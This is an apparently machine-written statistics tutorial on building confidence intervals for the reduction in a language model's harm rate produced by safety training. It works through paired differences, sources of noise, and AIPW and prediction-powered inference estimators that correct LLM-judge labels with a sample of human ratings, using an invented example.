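# Confidence intervals for the measured benefit of an AI safety intervention when machine-learning models help to estimate it

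## The quantity to estimate and the simplest valid interval

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI system to prevent harm. For a language model, it may be further training on dangerous requests, a filter that blocks some responses, or a paragraph of safety instructions placed before every conversation. To estimate how much harm the change prevents, an evaluator sends test prompts to the model with and without the intervention, marks each response as harmful or harmless, and compares the share of responses that are harmful in each case. The difference between the two shares is the estimate, and another batch of prompts would have given a somewhat different one. A confidence interval is a range that indicates how much the estimate varies between batches.

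Statisticians have long known how to calculate the interval when trained people read every response. This is rare in evaluations of language models, because models produce thousands of responses and people read slowly. A second language model often does most of the marking instead. Its mistakes can shift the whole interval away from the truth without widening it, and a reader who sees only the endpoints cannot detect the shift.

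The figures below come from an invented example. A developer has given a model safety training and has 4,000 test prompts, drawn at random from the kind of request that worries the company. The model from before the training (the unprotected model) responds harmfully to 20% of the prompts, and the trained model (the protected model) to 9%. Suppose first that trained raters have read all 8,000 responses.

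### Rates, standard errors and coverage

The harm rate is the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, which is 0.20 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The 4,000 prompts are a sample, but the developer cares about the population, which is all the requests of that kind that could have been in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this view for language-model tests in general, treating the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large set and the average over that set as the quantity to estimate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls the larger set a "question universe".

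The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the population's rate. For a yes-or-no label it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts, so the protected model's rate of 0.09 has a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/4,000) = 0.0045. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws scatter around the true value roughly in a bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.0045, or 0.081 to 0.099. The normal approximation is unreliable when prompts are few or harms are very rare, and the formula understates the standard error when prompts come in related groups, such as variants of one template.

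A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations, each with a fresh draw of prompts. This share is the method's coverage, and it can't be checked by looking at a single interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a demonstration comparing candidate prompts for a small AI application used one form of the bootstrap (a method that recomputes an estimate on many resampled copies of the data), and the intervals contained the true difference only 82% of the time. Standard errors that are too small also reduce coverage. Messing found in 2026 that standard errors from typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to the review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Even if the estimate is otherwise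 sound, a nominal 95% interval built on such a standard error has coverage between 57% and 76%.

### What the evaluator must fix first

Coverage is defined relative to a true value, which depends on choices that a formula can't determine. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the instruction "estimate the treatment effect" doesn't specify the versions of the treatment, the comparison, the population or the point in time. It warns of "target substitution", in which an analyst, human or AI, answers an easier question than the one at issue. The exact number that an evaluation is meant to estimate is called its target quantity, or estimand.

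The definition of harm should come first on the list. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI providers' usage policies, and scored every benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer on 13 open models. They generated each response once and reused it, so only the scoring varied. On the prompts of the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions, the unsafe share was 0.97 under its own scorer and 0.45, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.12 under the other four. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the scorer that gave 0.12 requires specific harmful detail. Safety training that teaches a model to answer dangerous requests vaguely instead of refusing them would look nearly worthless under the first definition and excellent under the second.

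The evaluator picks one labeling process and treats its verdict as the truth. A label from that process is a reference label, and the process is usually a group of trained human raters with a written rubric. A judge is a language model or other classifier that produces the same kind of label cheaply but with errors. The evaluator must score both models' responses with the same criteria and the same graders, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. That document, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard testing. Its rule still applies here, because if the rubric changes between the two models, part of the measured difference comes from the rubric.

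An evaluator may want to know how the models do on these 4,000 prompts alone, or how they would do on the broader set from which the prompts come. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and shows that each needs its own interval. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from sampling the test questions. In NIST's comparison of language models on a hard science benchmark, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not over the broader set. The developer in the example wants to know how the models would do on the broader set. No standard error accounts for differences between that set and the prompts real users send.

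The population also includes the different ways a request can be worded. Most safety benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each harmful request, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) finds that safety scores vary systematically with the arbitrary choice of phrasing. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal that variation. A test with one phrasing per request estimates the benefit only for requests phrased that way.

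The evaluator must also specify what "the two models" are, because a deployed system consists of trained weights plus filters, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and sampling settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards, and states which one was used in each test. It also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat application improved the handling of harmful requests. Safety training may therefore have a smaller benefit when the system prompt already contains such instructions. To attribute the difference to the training, the evaluator must keep everything else the same for both models, including the system prompt, filters, length limit and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). The evaluator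 must also state how many answers each model gives to each prompt. In the example, each model gives one answer per prompt, at the temperature that users get.

The result can be a difference or a ratio. The absolute reduction is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, or 11 fewer harmful responses per hundred prompts. The relative reduction is 0.11/0.20 = 55%. If the same training cut the rate on milder prompts from 0.020 to 0.009, the relative reduction would still be 55%, but the absolute reduction would be only 1.1 per hundred. Relative reductions sometimes generalize better from one population to another, but they give little information about how much harm disappears. They also need their own interval, because the denominator is also an estimate. In the example, the large-sample formula for a ratio gives roughly 51 to 59%. From here on, "benefit" means the absolute difference.

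Refusals of harmless requests are better measured separately, as a second target quantity with its own prompts. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, so a developer who looks only at harm can achieve any reduction in it by making the model refuse more, at users' expense. Combining both outcomes into one score would require a weight for each and would hide which of them changed. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which tests a method for making a model's output safer, computes over-refusal only on the safe prompts of XSTest, a test set designed to measure it. Anthropic's system card also reports results for harmful and benign requests separately, which shows that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

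### The paired difference

For any prompt, let Y0 be the harm label of the unprotected model's response, 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and let Y1 be the label of the protected model's response to the same prompt. The difference is

D = Y0 − Y1.

D is +1 where the intervention prevented a harm, −1 where the protected model did harm and the unprotected one did not, and 0 where the two labels agree. The benefit is the mean of D over the population of prompts and the models' random answers.

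A drug trial cannot observe D. Each patient takes the drug or the placebo, the outcome under the other treatment never happens, and the statistician has to compare groups of different people. Both versions of a language model can answer every prompt. Neither Y0 nor Y1 is missing because a prompt "received" the wrong treatment, and the evaluator needs no theory of which prompts got which model. (Records from actual deployment are another story, since there each conversation usually ran with one version only.)

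In the example the 4,000 prompts fall out like this:

| | Protected model harmful | Protected model harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model harmful | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Unprotected model harmless | 120 | 3,080 | 3,200 |
| Total | 360 | 3,640 | 4,000 |

D is +1 on 560 prompts, or 14%, and −1 on 120, or 3%. Its mean is 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11, which is of course also 0.20 − 0.09. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

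0.14 + 0.03 − 0.11² = 0.158.

The standard error is then √(0.158/4,000) = 0.0063, and the 95% interval is 0.11 ± 0.012, or 0.098 to 0.122. This simplest valid interval needs only the value of D for each prompt, from which we calculate the average and spread. It requires independently drawn prompts, enough of them for the normal approximation to apply, and reference labels for both responses.

Many evaluators would instead compute a standard error for each harm rate and combine them as if the rates came from unrelated tests. This gives a standard error of √((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.91)/4,000) = 0.0078. The estimate is still 0.11, but the interval is about a quarter wider, and the developer would need about 6,100 prompts to bring the standard error back down to 0.0063 with this method.

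Miller explains that pairing reduces the variance because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two labels rise and fall together. The covariance is usually positive, because some prompts are hard for both models and many are easy for both, and the unpaired formula leaves it out. In the invented example, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.042, so the paired variance is 0.242 − 2 × 0.042 = 0.158, as before. The correlation there is 0.37, and pairing removes about a third of the variance. It also removes a third in a case Miller works through, with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests, and calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance.

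How much pairing reduces the standard error varies widely in practice. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested language models before and after fine-tuning on the same 100 questions per language. A before-and-after test of safety training has the same design but counts harms instead of right answers. The paper calculated its intervals from the questions whose result changed, as above, and its paired standard errors were 18 to 91% of the unpaired ones. In the example above, the paired standard error is 81% of the unpaired one.

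The unpaired interval is cautious only when the covariance is positive. If an intervention mostly made the model safe on prompts where it had been dangerous and dangerous on prompts where it had been safe, the covariance would be negative and the unpaired interval would be too narrow. When both models answer the same prompts, the paired formula is correct in either case.

### Question noise and answer noise

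The training may have caused some of the 120 results on which the protected model did worse, but others may be due to chance, because a language model draws its answers at random and can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts changed label at least once. The average share of prompts that changed label was 7.8% with temperature fixed at zero and 19.4% with it fixed at 1.0. Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five byte-identical answers to 154 of the prompts,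 and the judge still labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. Larsen notes that larger models may behave differently.

Two sources of chance therefore feed into the standard error. Question noise comes from which prompts happened to be in the sample. Answer noise comes from which answers the models happened to give. They add up:

variance of D = variance between prompts of the expected difference + average variance of the difference within a prompt.

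If each model answers each prompt K times and the evaluator averages the labels for each prompt, the within-prompt part of the variance shrinks to 1/K of its size. The between-prompt part does not change, and only more prompts can reduce it. In Miller's worked case, a single model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeated answers to one prompt must stay together in the calculation, because counting them as separate prompts would overstate the evidence. *The Tokens Strike Back* keeps them together by resampling whole prompts, each with its answers from all three seeds.

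Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts on real models, calling them data noise and prediction noise. One benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With an unpaired analysis and one answer per question, two typical models with accuracy of about 50% must differ by at least 12 percentage points on it for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, with 1,000 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, the paired standard error due to questions was typically less than half the one due to answers. For two training runs from the same starting checkpoint, tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the one due to answers.

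That last comparison is the closest to a safety intervention, which also compares two closely related models. If the MATH500 proportion held in the invented example, answer noise would make up four fifths of the 0.158, and collecting four answers per model and prompt would reduce the standard error from 0.0063 to 0.0040. But Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether other tests behave the same way. Safety tests may not. Question noise is small in Wang's data because two similar models have similar chances of success on each question. Safety training aims to change those chances on some prompts and cannot improve the result on prompts that the old model already refused, so the expected difference may vary a lot from prompt to prompt. An evaluator can check this by collecting a few answers per prompt. With small K, the estimate of question noise includes leftover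 answer noise, which the evaluator has to subtract. When Wang skipped this correction with five answers per question on MATH500, the estimate was off by about 70%.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness in the answers, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. A prompt that draws a harmful answer three times in ten at the usual temperature may never draw one at temperature zero, and one that does so seven times in ten may always draw one. This turns randomness within prompts into variation between prompts, which averaging repeated answers cannot remove. In Miller's true-or-false illustration, the minimum variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and in another the average score moves from 2/3 to 3/4. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that answer noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, with about the same total.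 For a harm rate, the shift in the average matters more than the noise, because users do not get the model at temperature zero.

Larsen's stronger conclusion from unstable answers, that testing each prompt once is insufficient, is fair for classifying individual prompts as safe or unsafe but not for estimating the average harm rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 configurations only 92.5% of the time. A single answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate, though a less precise one, because a prompt with a 30% chance of harm contributes 0.3 on average whether the model answers once or ten times. Majority voting would give a worse estimate because it would record that prompt as harmless.

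### When raters can label only 400 prompts

We supposed above that the raters had read every response, but they have time for only 800. The developer picks 400 of the 4,000 prompts at random, and the raters label both models' responses to each. A judge labels all 8,000 responses. Every prompt therefore has the same labelling probability, the chance of receiving reference labels, which the developer set at 0.10.

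All the responses exist, but 3,600 prompts have no reference labels, so D is unknown for those prompts.

The developer could ignore the judge. A random 400 out of a random 4,000 is still a random sample of the population, so the paired interval remains valid, with a standard error of √(0.158/400) = 0.0199. If the estimate again came out at 0.11, the interval would run from 0.071 to 0.149, about three times as wide as with full labelling. All the information comes from the prompts where the labels differ, and a sample of this size would contain about 68 of them. Under Miller's formula for planning a test, a true difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be detected with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. That is 1.8 percentage points with all 4,000 prompts labelled and 5.6 with 400 labelled.

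As long as new prompts are available, one answer per model on each prompt is a better use of human labels than repeated answers, because adding prompts reduces both prompt noise and answer noise. If raters used 800 labels to read two answers per model on 200 prompts instead of one on 400, the standard error would rise to 0.0218, even if answer noise made up four fifths of the variance. The judge's labels are cheap enough that repeated answers can be worthwhile.

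The developer could instead ignore the raters, apply the paired formula to the judge's 4,000 pairs of labels, and report an interval about as narrow as the one with full labelling. That interval would be centred on the difference in the judge's labels, which need not equal the difference in reference labels. If they differ, adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value. The possible error is not trivial. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept one judge model and varied its instructions across 12 versions, and the measured harm rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3 to 37.5%. Across the tested models, most of the variation came from rewordings that kept the structure and framing of the instructions the same. Some of this error may cancel when the evaluator subtracts one model's rate from the other's, but only if the judge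 makes similar errors on both.

The International Network's document asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The 400 prompts are such a sample, and the evaluator can also use them to measure how far the judge's labels are off on average and subtract that amount from the estimate. The evaluator then uses the judge's labels to build an auxiliary model that predicts D for every prompt. This model, which statisticians call a nuisance function, helps the estimation but is not of interest itself. If it predicts the raters' labels well, the standard error can fall from 0.0199 towards 0.0063, the figure for full labelling. With poor predictions, the developer has little more information than the 400 prompts provide.

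## The efficient estimator: predictions corrected by labelled cases

The augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) estimator combines the judge's labels, which cover all 4,000 prompts but may be wrong on average, with the raters' labels, which are right by definition but cover only 400. It averages a prediction of D over all the prompts, then adds the average of D minus its prediction over the 400 prompts the raters labelled. The estimator goes back to a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao on regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing. Here the outcome D is missing for every prompt the raters didn't label.

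### Predict everywhere, then add the average error

Let f be a prediction of D. It can draw on anything the evaluator has for every prompt: the text, both responses and the judge's labels. In the example, f depends only on the judge's difference J, which is the judge's label for the unprotected model's response minus its label for the protected model's. J is +1 on 700 prompts, −1 on 100 and 0 on the other 3,200, so it averages 0.150. In an earlier round of testing with its own human labels, D averaged 0.74 where J was +1, −0.70 where J was −1 and 0.005 where J was 0. The evaluator uses these three numbers as f. Over all 4,000 prompts, f averages

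(700 × 0.74 − 100 × 0.70 + 3,200 × 0.005)/4,000 = 0.116.

The raters then label the 400 randomly chosen prompts, with these results:

| Judge's difference J | Prediction f | Raters: D = +1 | Raters: D = 0 | Raters: D = −1 | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.74 | 52 | 17 | 0 | 69 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 4 | 314 | 6 | 324 |
| −1 | −0.70 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | | 56 | 332 | 12 | 400 |

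On these prompts D averages 0.110 and f averages 0.119, so the average error D − f is −0.009. The AIPW estimate of the benefit is 0.116 − 0.009 = 0.107.

To see why this works for any f, write the estimator as one average over all N prompts:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [f + (R/p)(D − f)].

Here R is 1 if the prompt has reference labels and 0 otherwise, and p is the labelling probability, 0.10 in the example. Each labelled prompt's error counts ten times because it stands in for ten prompts. If we repeated the random choice of which prompts to label, keeping one prompt and its responses fixed, R would equal 1 in a share p of the repetitions. R/p would therefore average 1, and the term in brackets would average f + (D − f) = D, because the prediction f cancels out. The estimator's expected value is therefore the mean of D over the population, which is the benefit.

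The proof needs no assumption about the quality of f. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe this estimator as unbiased in finite samples for any fixed f. A poor f only reduces precision. If the evaluator made a sign error and used −J as the prediction, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.037, nearly twice that from the human labels alone.

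The proof does need two other things. First, f must be fixed without using the labels that correct it, which is why the example takes f from an earlier round. Training f on the same 400 labels requires extra care. Second, the evaluator must control which prompts get labels. If raters skip long or upsetting responses, the labelling probability for those prompts is no longer 0.10 and becomes unknown.

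### The standard error

The estimate can also be split into two parts:

estimate = average D over all prompts + (average error on labelled prompts − average error on all prompts).

The first part is the answer that full labelling would have given, and its variance is Var(D)/N. The second part is the gap between a random subset's average error and the whole set's. For any given set of prompts this gap averages zero over the random choice of subset, so it is uncorrelated with the first part. With n = pN labelled prompts, its variance is Var(D − f) × (1/n − 1/N). Adding the two gives

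variance = [Var(D) + ((1 − p)/p) × Var(D − f)]/N.

The formula gives the expected result in two extreme cases. If f is always 0, it reduces to Var(D)/n, the variance from the human labels alone. If f always equals D, it reduces to Var(D)/N, the variance if the raters had read everything.

In the example, Var(D) is 0.158 and the errors in the table have a variance of 0.06. The variance of the estimate is (0.158 + 9 × 0.06)/4,000, which gives a standard error of 0.0132 and a 95% interval of 0.081 to 0.133. The human labels alone give 0.110, with an interval of 0.071 to 0.149. The judge alone gives 0.150, with an interval of 0.137 to 0.163. The judge's interval is the narrowest of the three, but it excludes 0.11, the benefit the raters would have measured by reading all 8,000 responses.

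An evaluator using only human labels would need about 905 labelled prompts to match the width of the AIPW interval. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) call this number the effective sample size in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, which presents a software library for such estimates. In this case, using the judge was equivalent to labelling about 505 more prompts.

Prediction errors contribute 0.54 of the 0.698 in the numerator, so more unlabelled prompts would help little. With 400 labels, the standard error could not fall below √(0.06/400) = 0.0122 even if the supply of unlabelled prompts were unlimited. Better predictions would help more, since halving the error variance would reduce the standard error to 0.0103.

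The same standard error comes from the spread of the influence values. A prompt's influence value is its contribution to the estimator's error:

f + (R/p)(D − f) − benefit.

To calculate the influence values, the evaluator substitutes the estimate for the unknown benefit. Adding a constant to f does not change the estimate when exactly 400 prompts have labels, so the evaluator can first subtract 0.009 from f to make its errors on the labelled prompts average zero. An unlabelled prompt with J = +1 then has an influence value of 0.731 − 0.107 = 0.62. A labelled prompt with J = +1 has a value of 3.3 if the raters agreed with the judge and −6.7 if they found no difference. The four labelled prompts where the judge missed a prevented harm have values of about 9.9. The standard deviation of all 4,000 values is 0.835, and dividing it by √4,000 again gives a standard error of 0.0132. Listing the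 largest values also shows which prompts the interval depends on most.

### The best prediction and the efficiency bound

Let m be the expected value of D given everything observed about a prompt and its two responses. The prediction error splits into D − m, which is the part of the raters' verdict that nothing observed could predict, and m − f, which is the fault of the prediction. These are uncorrelated, so

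Var(D − f) = Var(D − m) + Var(m − f).

No choice of f changes the first term. The second is zero when f equals m, or differs from it only by a constant. The best prediction is therefore the expected D given everything observed, and the variance that it produces is the efficiency bound:

[Var(D) + ((1 − p)/p) × Var(D − m)]/N.

So far this shows only that m is the best choice within the AIPW family, but the bound also applies to other kinds of estimator. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022), a review of the theory, describes the bound as the counterpart of the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical limit on the precision of an unbiased estimator in a model with a few parameters. An estimator that ignores the data can beat any bound by luck. An evaluator who always answered 0.11 would have no error if the benefit happened to be 0.11, but would do badly if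 it were 0.13. The theorem therefore bounds the worst-case mean squared error over distributions very close to the true one. In large samples, no estimator can make this error smaller than the variance of the efficient influence function (here, the influence values computed with f = m) divided by N. An estimator that reaches this limit is called efficient.

In tests of language models, the limit can be quite low. The evaluator sees the responses, so the randomness in the models' answers does not stop f from predicting D. The only unavoidable error comes from the part of the raters' verdict that nobody could predict from reading the responses, because the case is borderline or the raters are inconsistent.

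The bound also depends on what the evaluator observes. In the example, f uses only J, which is 0 whether the judge marked both responses harmless or both harmful. The raters probably disagree with the judge more often in the second case. An f that treated the four combinations of labels separately, or used the prompt's topic or the judge's stated confidence, might have smaller errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the efficient estimator for a mean when only the judge's label is observed, and extends it to use additional information.

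A language model can also supply f directly, by estimating from the prompt and both responses the probability that raters would call each response harmful. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, do something similar for mathematics tests with few questions. They ask the tested model which of two other solutions is better, and a second, off-the-shelf model uses that choice to predict whether the tested model answers correctly. Because the second model was trained beforehand and without the test data, they can treat its predictions as fixed.

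An efficient estimator has the smallest large-sample variance that the available data allow, but that variance may still be large. If the judge's labels were pure noise, the efficient estimator would be the average of the raters' 400 values of D, which has a wide interval. The estimate also applies only to the population that the prompts represent. If the 4,000 prompts do not resemble real requests, the efficient estimator gives a precise estimate of the benefit for the wrong population.

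The bound is for a given labelling plan, and a better plan can lower it. Merad and colleagues' library can set each prompt's labelling probability in proportion to a measure of the judge's uncertainty, and divide each labelled error by that probability. In the example, the errors are largest where the judge reported a difference. Labelling about 19% of the prompts with J = +1, 17% of those with J = −1 and 8% of the rest would still take 400 labels on average, and would reduce the standard error from 0.0132 to about 0.0123. The unbiasedness proof still holds because the evaluator knows every probability, so a poor measure of uncertainty wastes labels but does not bias the estimate.

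### How many labels a judge saves

The gain from a judge depends on the correlation r between its differences J and the raters' differences D. If f is the best straight-line prediction of D from J, Var(D − f) is (1 − r²) × Var(D). The variance formula then implies that the evaluator can reach the same precision while saving a share (1 − p) × r² of the human labels. In the example r is 0.79, so the share is 0.9 × 0.62 = 56%, and 400 labels with the judge give the same precision as roughly 905 without it.

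*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the r² rule for comparisons of two machine-translation systems on the same inputs, which have the same form as D. Here r is the correlation between the judge's and the raters' differences in score for two responses to the same prompt. A judge that is good at telling easy prompts from dangerous ones may agree with raters on most single responses but still be poor at identifying which of two responses to the same prompt is worse. Because r is squared, even a moderately good judge, with a correlation of 0.5, saves at most a quarter of the labels.

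Gao and colleagues tested the method on six translation datasets by hiding most of the human scores and repeating each comparison 1,000 times. With a language model as the judge, nominal 95% intervals built from its scores alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. Giving the two translation systems different inputs increased the variance of the corrected estimate in nearly all cases, by an average of 11% to 167% depending on the dataset. The evaluator should therefore predict and correct the paired difference itself whenever both models answered the same prompts.

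Merad and colleagues report a case closer to safety training. They used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations in which experts have marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. The experts found risk in 52.5% of the conversations and the judge in about 65.5%, and the correlation between their labels was 0.59. The researchers kept 100 expert labels, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Intervals from the judge alone had coverage far below the target, while the corrected intervals matched it at every confidence level tested. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.59 makes those 100 labels worth about 140, which is a useful gain, but the evaluator would still need the raters.

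### PPI and its variants

Many evaluators know this approach as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. PPI averages f over only the unlabelled prompts, then adds the average error on the labelled ones. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that it is an AIPW estimator whose prediction is f/(1 − p) instead of f. In the example, PPI multiplies every prediction by 1/0.9. This scaling makes PPI inefficient even when f is the best possible prediction. The loss of efficiency is trivial when 1% of prompts have labels, but when half do, PPI doubles every prediction.

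PPI++, from the same group, multiplies the predictions by a weight chosen to minimise the estimated variance. A weight of zero gives the average of the human labels, so in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as the labels alone. Plain PPI and AIPW with an untested f can be less precise than the labels alone. In the example, the best multiple of J to use in the AIPW formula is 0.77, because the raters confirm only about three quarters of the judge's differences.

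Every method in the table uses the same 400 labels. Where f is the raw J, the evaluator has used the judge's differences without adjusting them.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent human-labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.150 | 0.0067 | 0.137 to 0.163 | none: biased |
| Human labels alone | 0.110 | 0.0199 | 0.071 to 0.149 | 400 |
| PPI, f = J | 0.104 | 0.0148 | 0.075 to 0.133 | about 720 |
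| AIPW, f = J | 0.105 | 0.0139 | 0.078 to 0.132 | about 820 |
| AIPW, f from earlier labels | 0.107 | 0.0132 | 0.081 to 0.133 | about 905 |
| PPI++, f = J | 0.106 | 0.0132 | 0.080 to 0.132 | about 910 |

The slight advantage of PPI++ over the prediction from earlier labels is probably not real, because PPI++ uses the weight that minimises the variance on these same labels. The four corrected estimates differ by much less than their standard errors.

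A single weight cannot correct for a curved relationship between the score and the true risk, which may arise when a judge rates harm from 1 to 10. Recalibrated PPI, which Ji, Lei and Zrnic proposed in 2025, fits a flexible machine-learning model of the expected label given the judge's score, and uses that model as f. Van der Laan and van der Laan propose simpler adjustments, called calibrated PPI. Linear calibration fits a straight line from scores to labels and is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic calibration fits the best curve that never decreases. In large samples, it is at least as precise as AIPW with any other never-decreasing transformation of the score.

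Van der Laan and van der Laan show how much this can matter with two public benchmarks. One records how often people prefer a given model's answer, and the other records which of two answers is correct. They used published scores from several evaluator models and repeated the random choice of labelled cases 200 times. With 100 labels, the average squared error on the preference benchmark was 0.0014 for human labels alone and 0.495 for PPI with raw scores. An error of 0.495 makes the estimate useless, because the quantity being estimated is a rate between 0 and 1. The largest errors came from evaluators whose scores were on a very different scale from the labels. PPI is still unbiased with such scores, but an unbiased estimate is of little use when it is this imprecise.

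Linear calibration removed the damage but produced only modest gains. It corrects the scale of a score but cannot add information. Compared with human labels alone, it reduced the average squared error by 2.4% on the preference benchmark and 9.8% on the correctness benchmark with 100 labels, and by 2.6% and 10.5% with 400. With 100 labels, its nominal 90% intervals covered the true value 90.9% of the time on the preference benchmark and 93.1% on the correctness benchmark.

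A separate simulation used an informative but badly scaled score, with 400 labelled and 6,400 unlabelled cases. Three calibrated estimators had typical errors of 0.0164 to 0.0166, compared with 0.0172 for PPI and 0.0175 for AIPW with the raw score. The calibrated estimators' nominal 95% intervals covered the true value in only 91.0 to 93.2% of runs, so an evaluator with 400 labels cannot treat the large-sample theory as exact.

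The official PPI package can also reduce precision, because it restricts the PPI++ weight to between 0 and 1, so the weight cannot scale up scores that are too tightly bunched. On three standard datasets, van der Laan and van der Laan found that removing the restriction reduced the average squared error in 29 of 30 configurations.

If f already predicts D on the right scale, as a model trained on earlier human labels may, AIPW can use it directly. A raw judge score needs calibration first. For a judge that gives yes-or-no labels, PPI++ is enough. For a graded score, fitting a straight line is safer with few labels, and an isotonic curve becomes worthwhile with more labels if the relationship is clearly curved. Plain PPI's only advantage over these methods is its simplicity.

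### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older method corrects the harm rate without predicting individual labels. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its specificity, the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmless. The corrected rate is

harm rate = (share marked harmful + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

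If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and it marks 26% of responses as harmful, the corrected rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20. To estimate the benefit, the evaluator corrects each model's rate and subtracts. Each model may need its own sensitivity and specificity. If both models had the same values, the judge's difference would be smaller than the true one, because the correction divides the judge's difference by a number below 1. In the example, however, the judge's difference is larger than the raters'.

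Chen and colleagues prove how these methods rank in precision for yes-or-no labels when the evaluator chooses the labelled cases at random. In large samples, the efficient estimator, PPI++ with the best weight, and the maximum-likelihood estimator (which fits the harm rate and both error rates together) are equally precise. Plain PPI is less precise, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise still unless the judge is perfect. The correction loses precision because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If both are 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so the correction multiplies every error in the numerator by five. In their simulations with such a judge, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

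They then compared the methods on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The data compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 human choices for each pair. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, served as judges. The researchers kept a random 10% of the human choices as labels, hid the rest, and built 90% intervals for Claude's win rate. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

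| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | from 0% to nearly 100% | not valid |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | close to 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The judge-only intervals had 0% coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, and nearly perfect coverage in one, where the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

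The comparison confirms the ranking but doesn't show that the judges were worth using, because it leaves out the average of the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near one half, the usual formula for that average gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best in the table. The judges were weak: their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, on a scale where 1 is random guessing and 2 is perfect. At the lower end, the correlation with human choices is about 0.14, which reduces the number of labels needed by roughly 2%.

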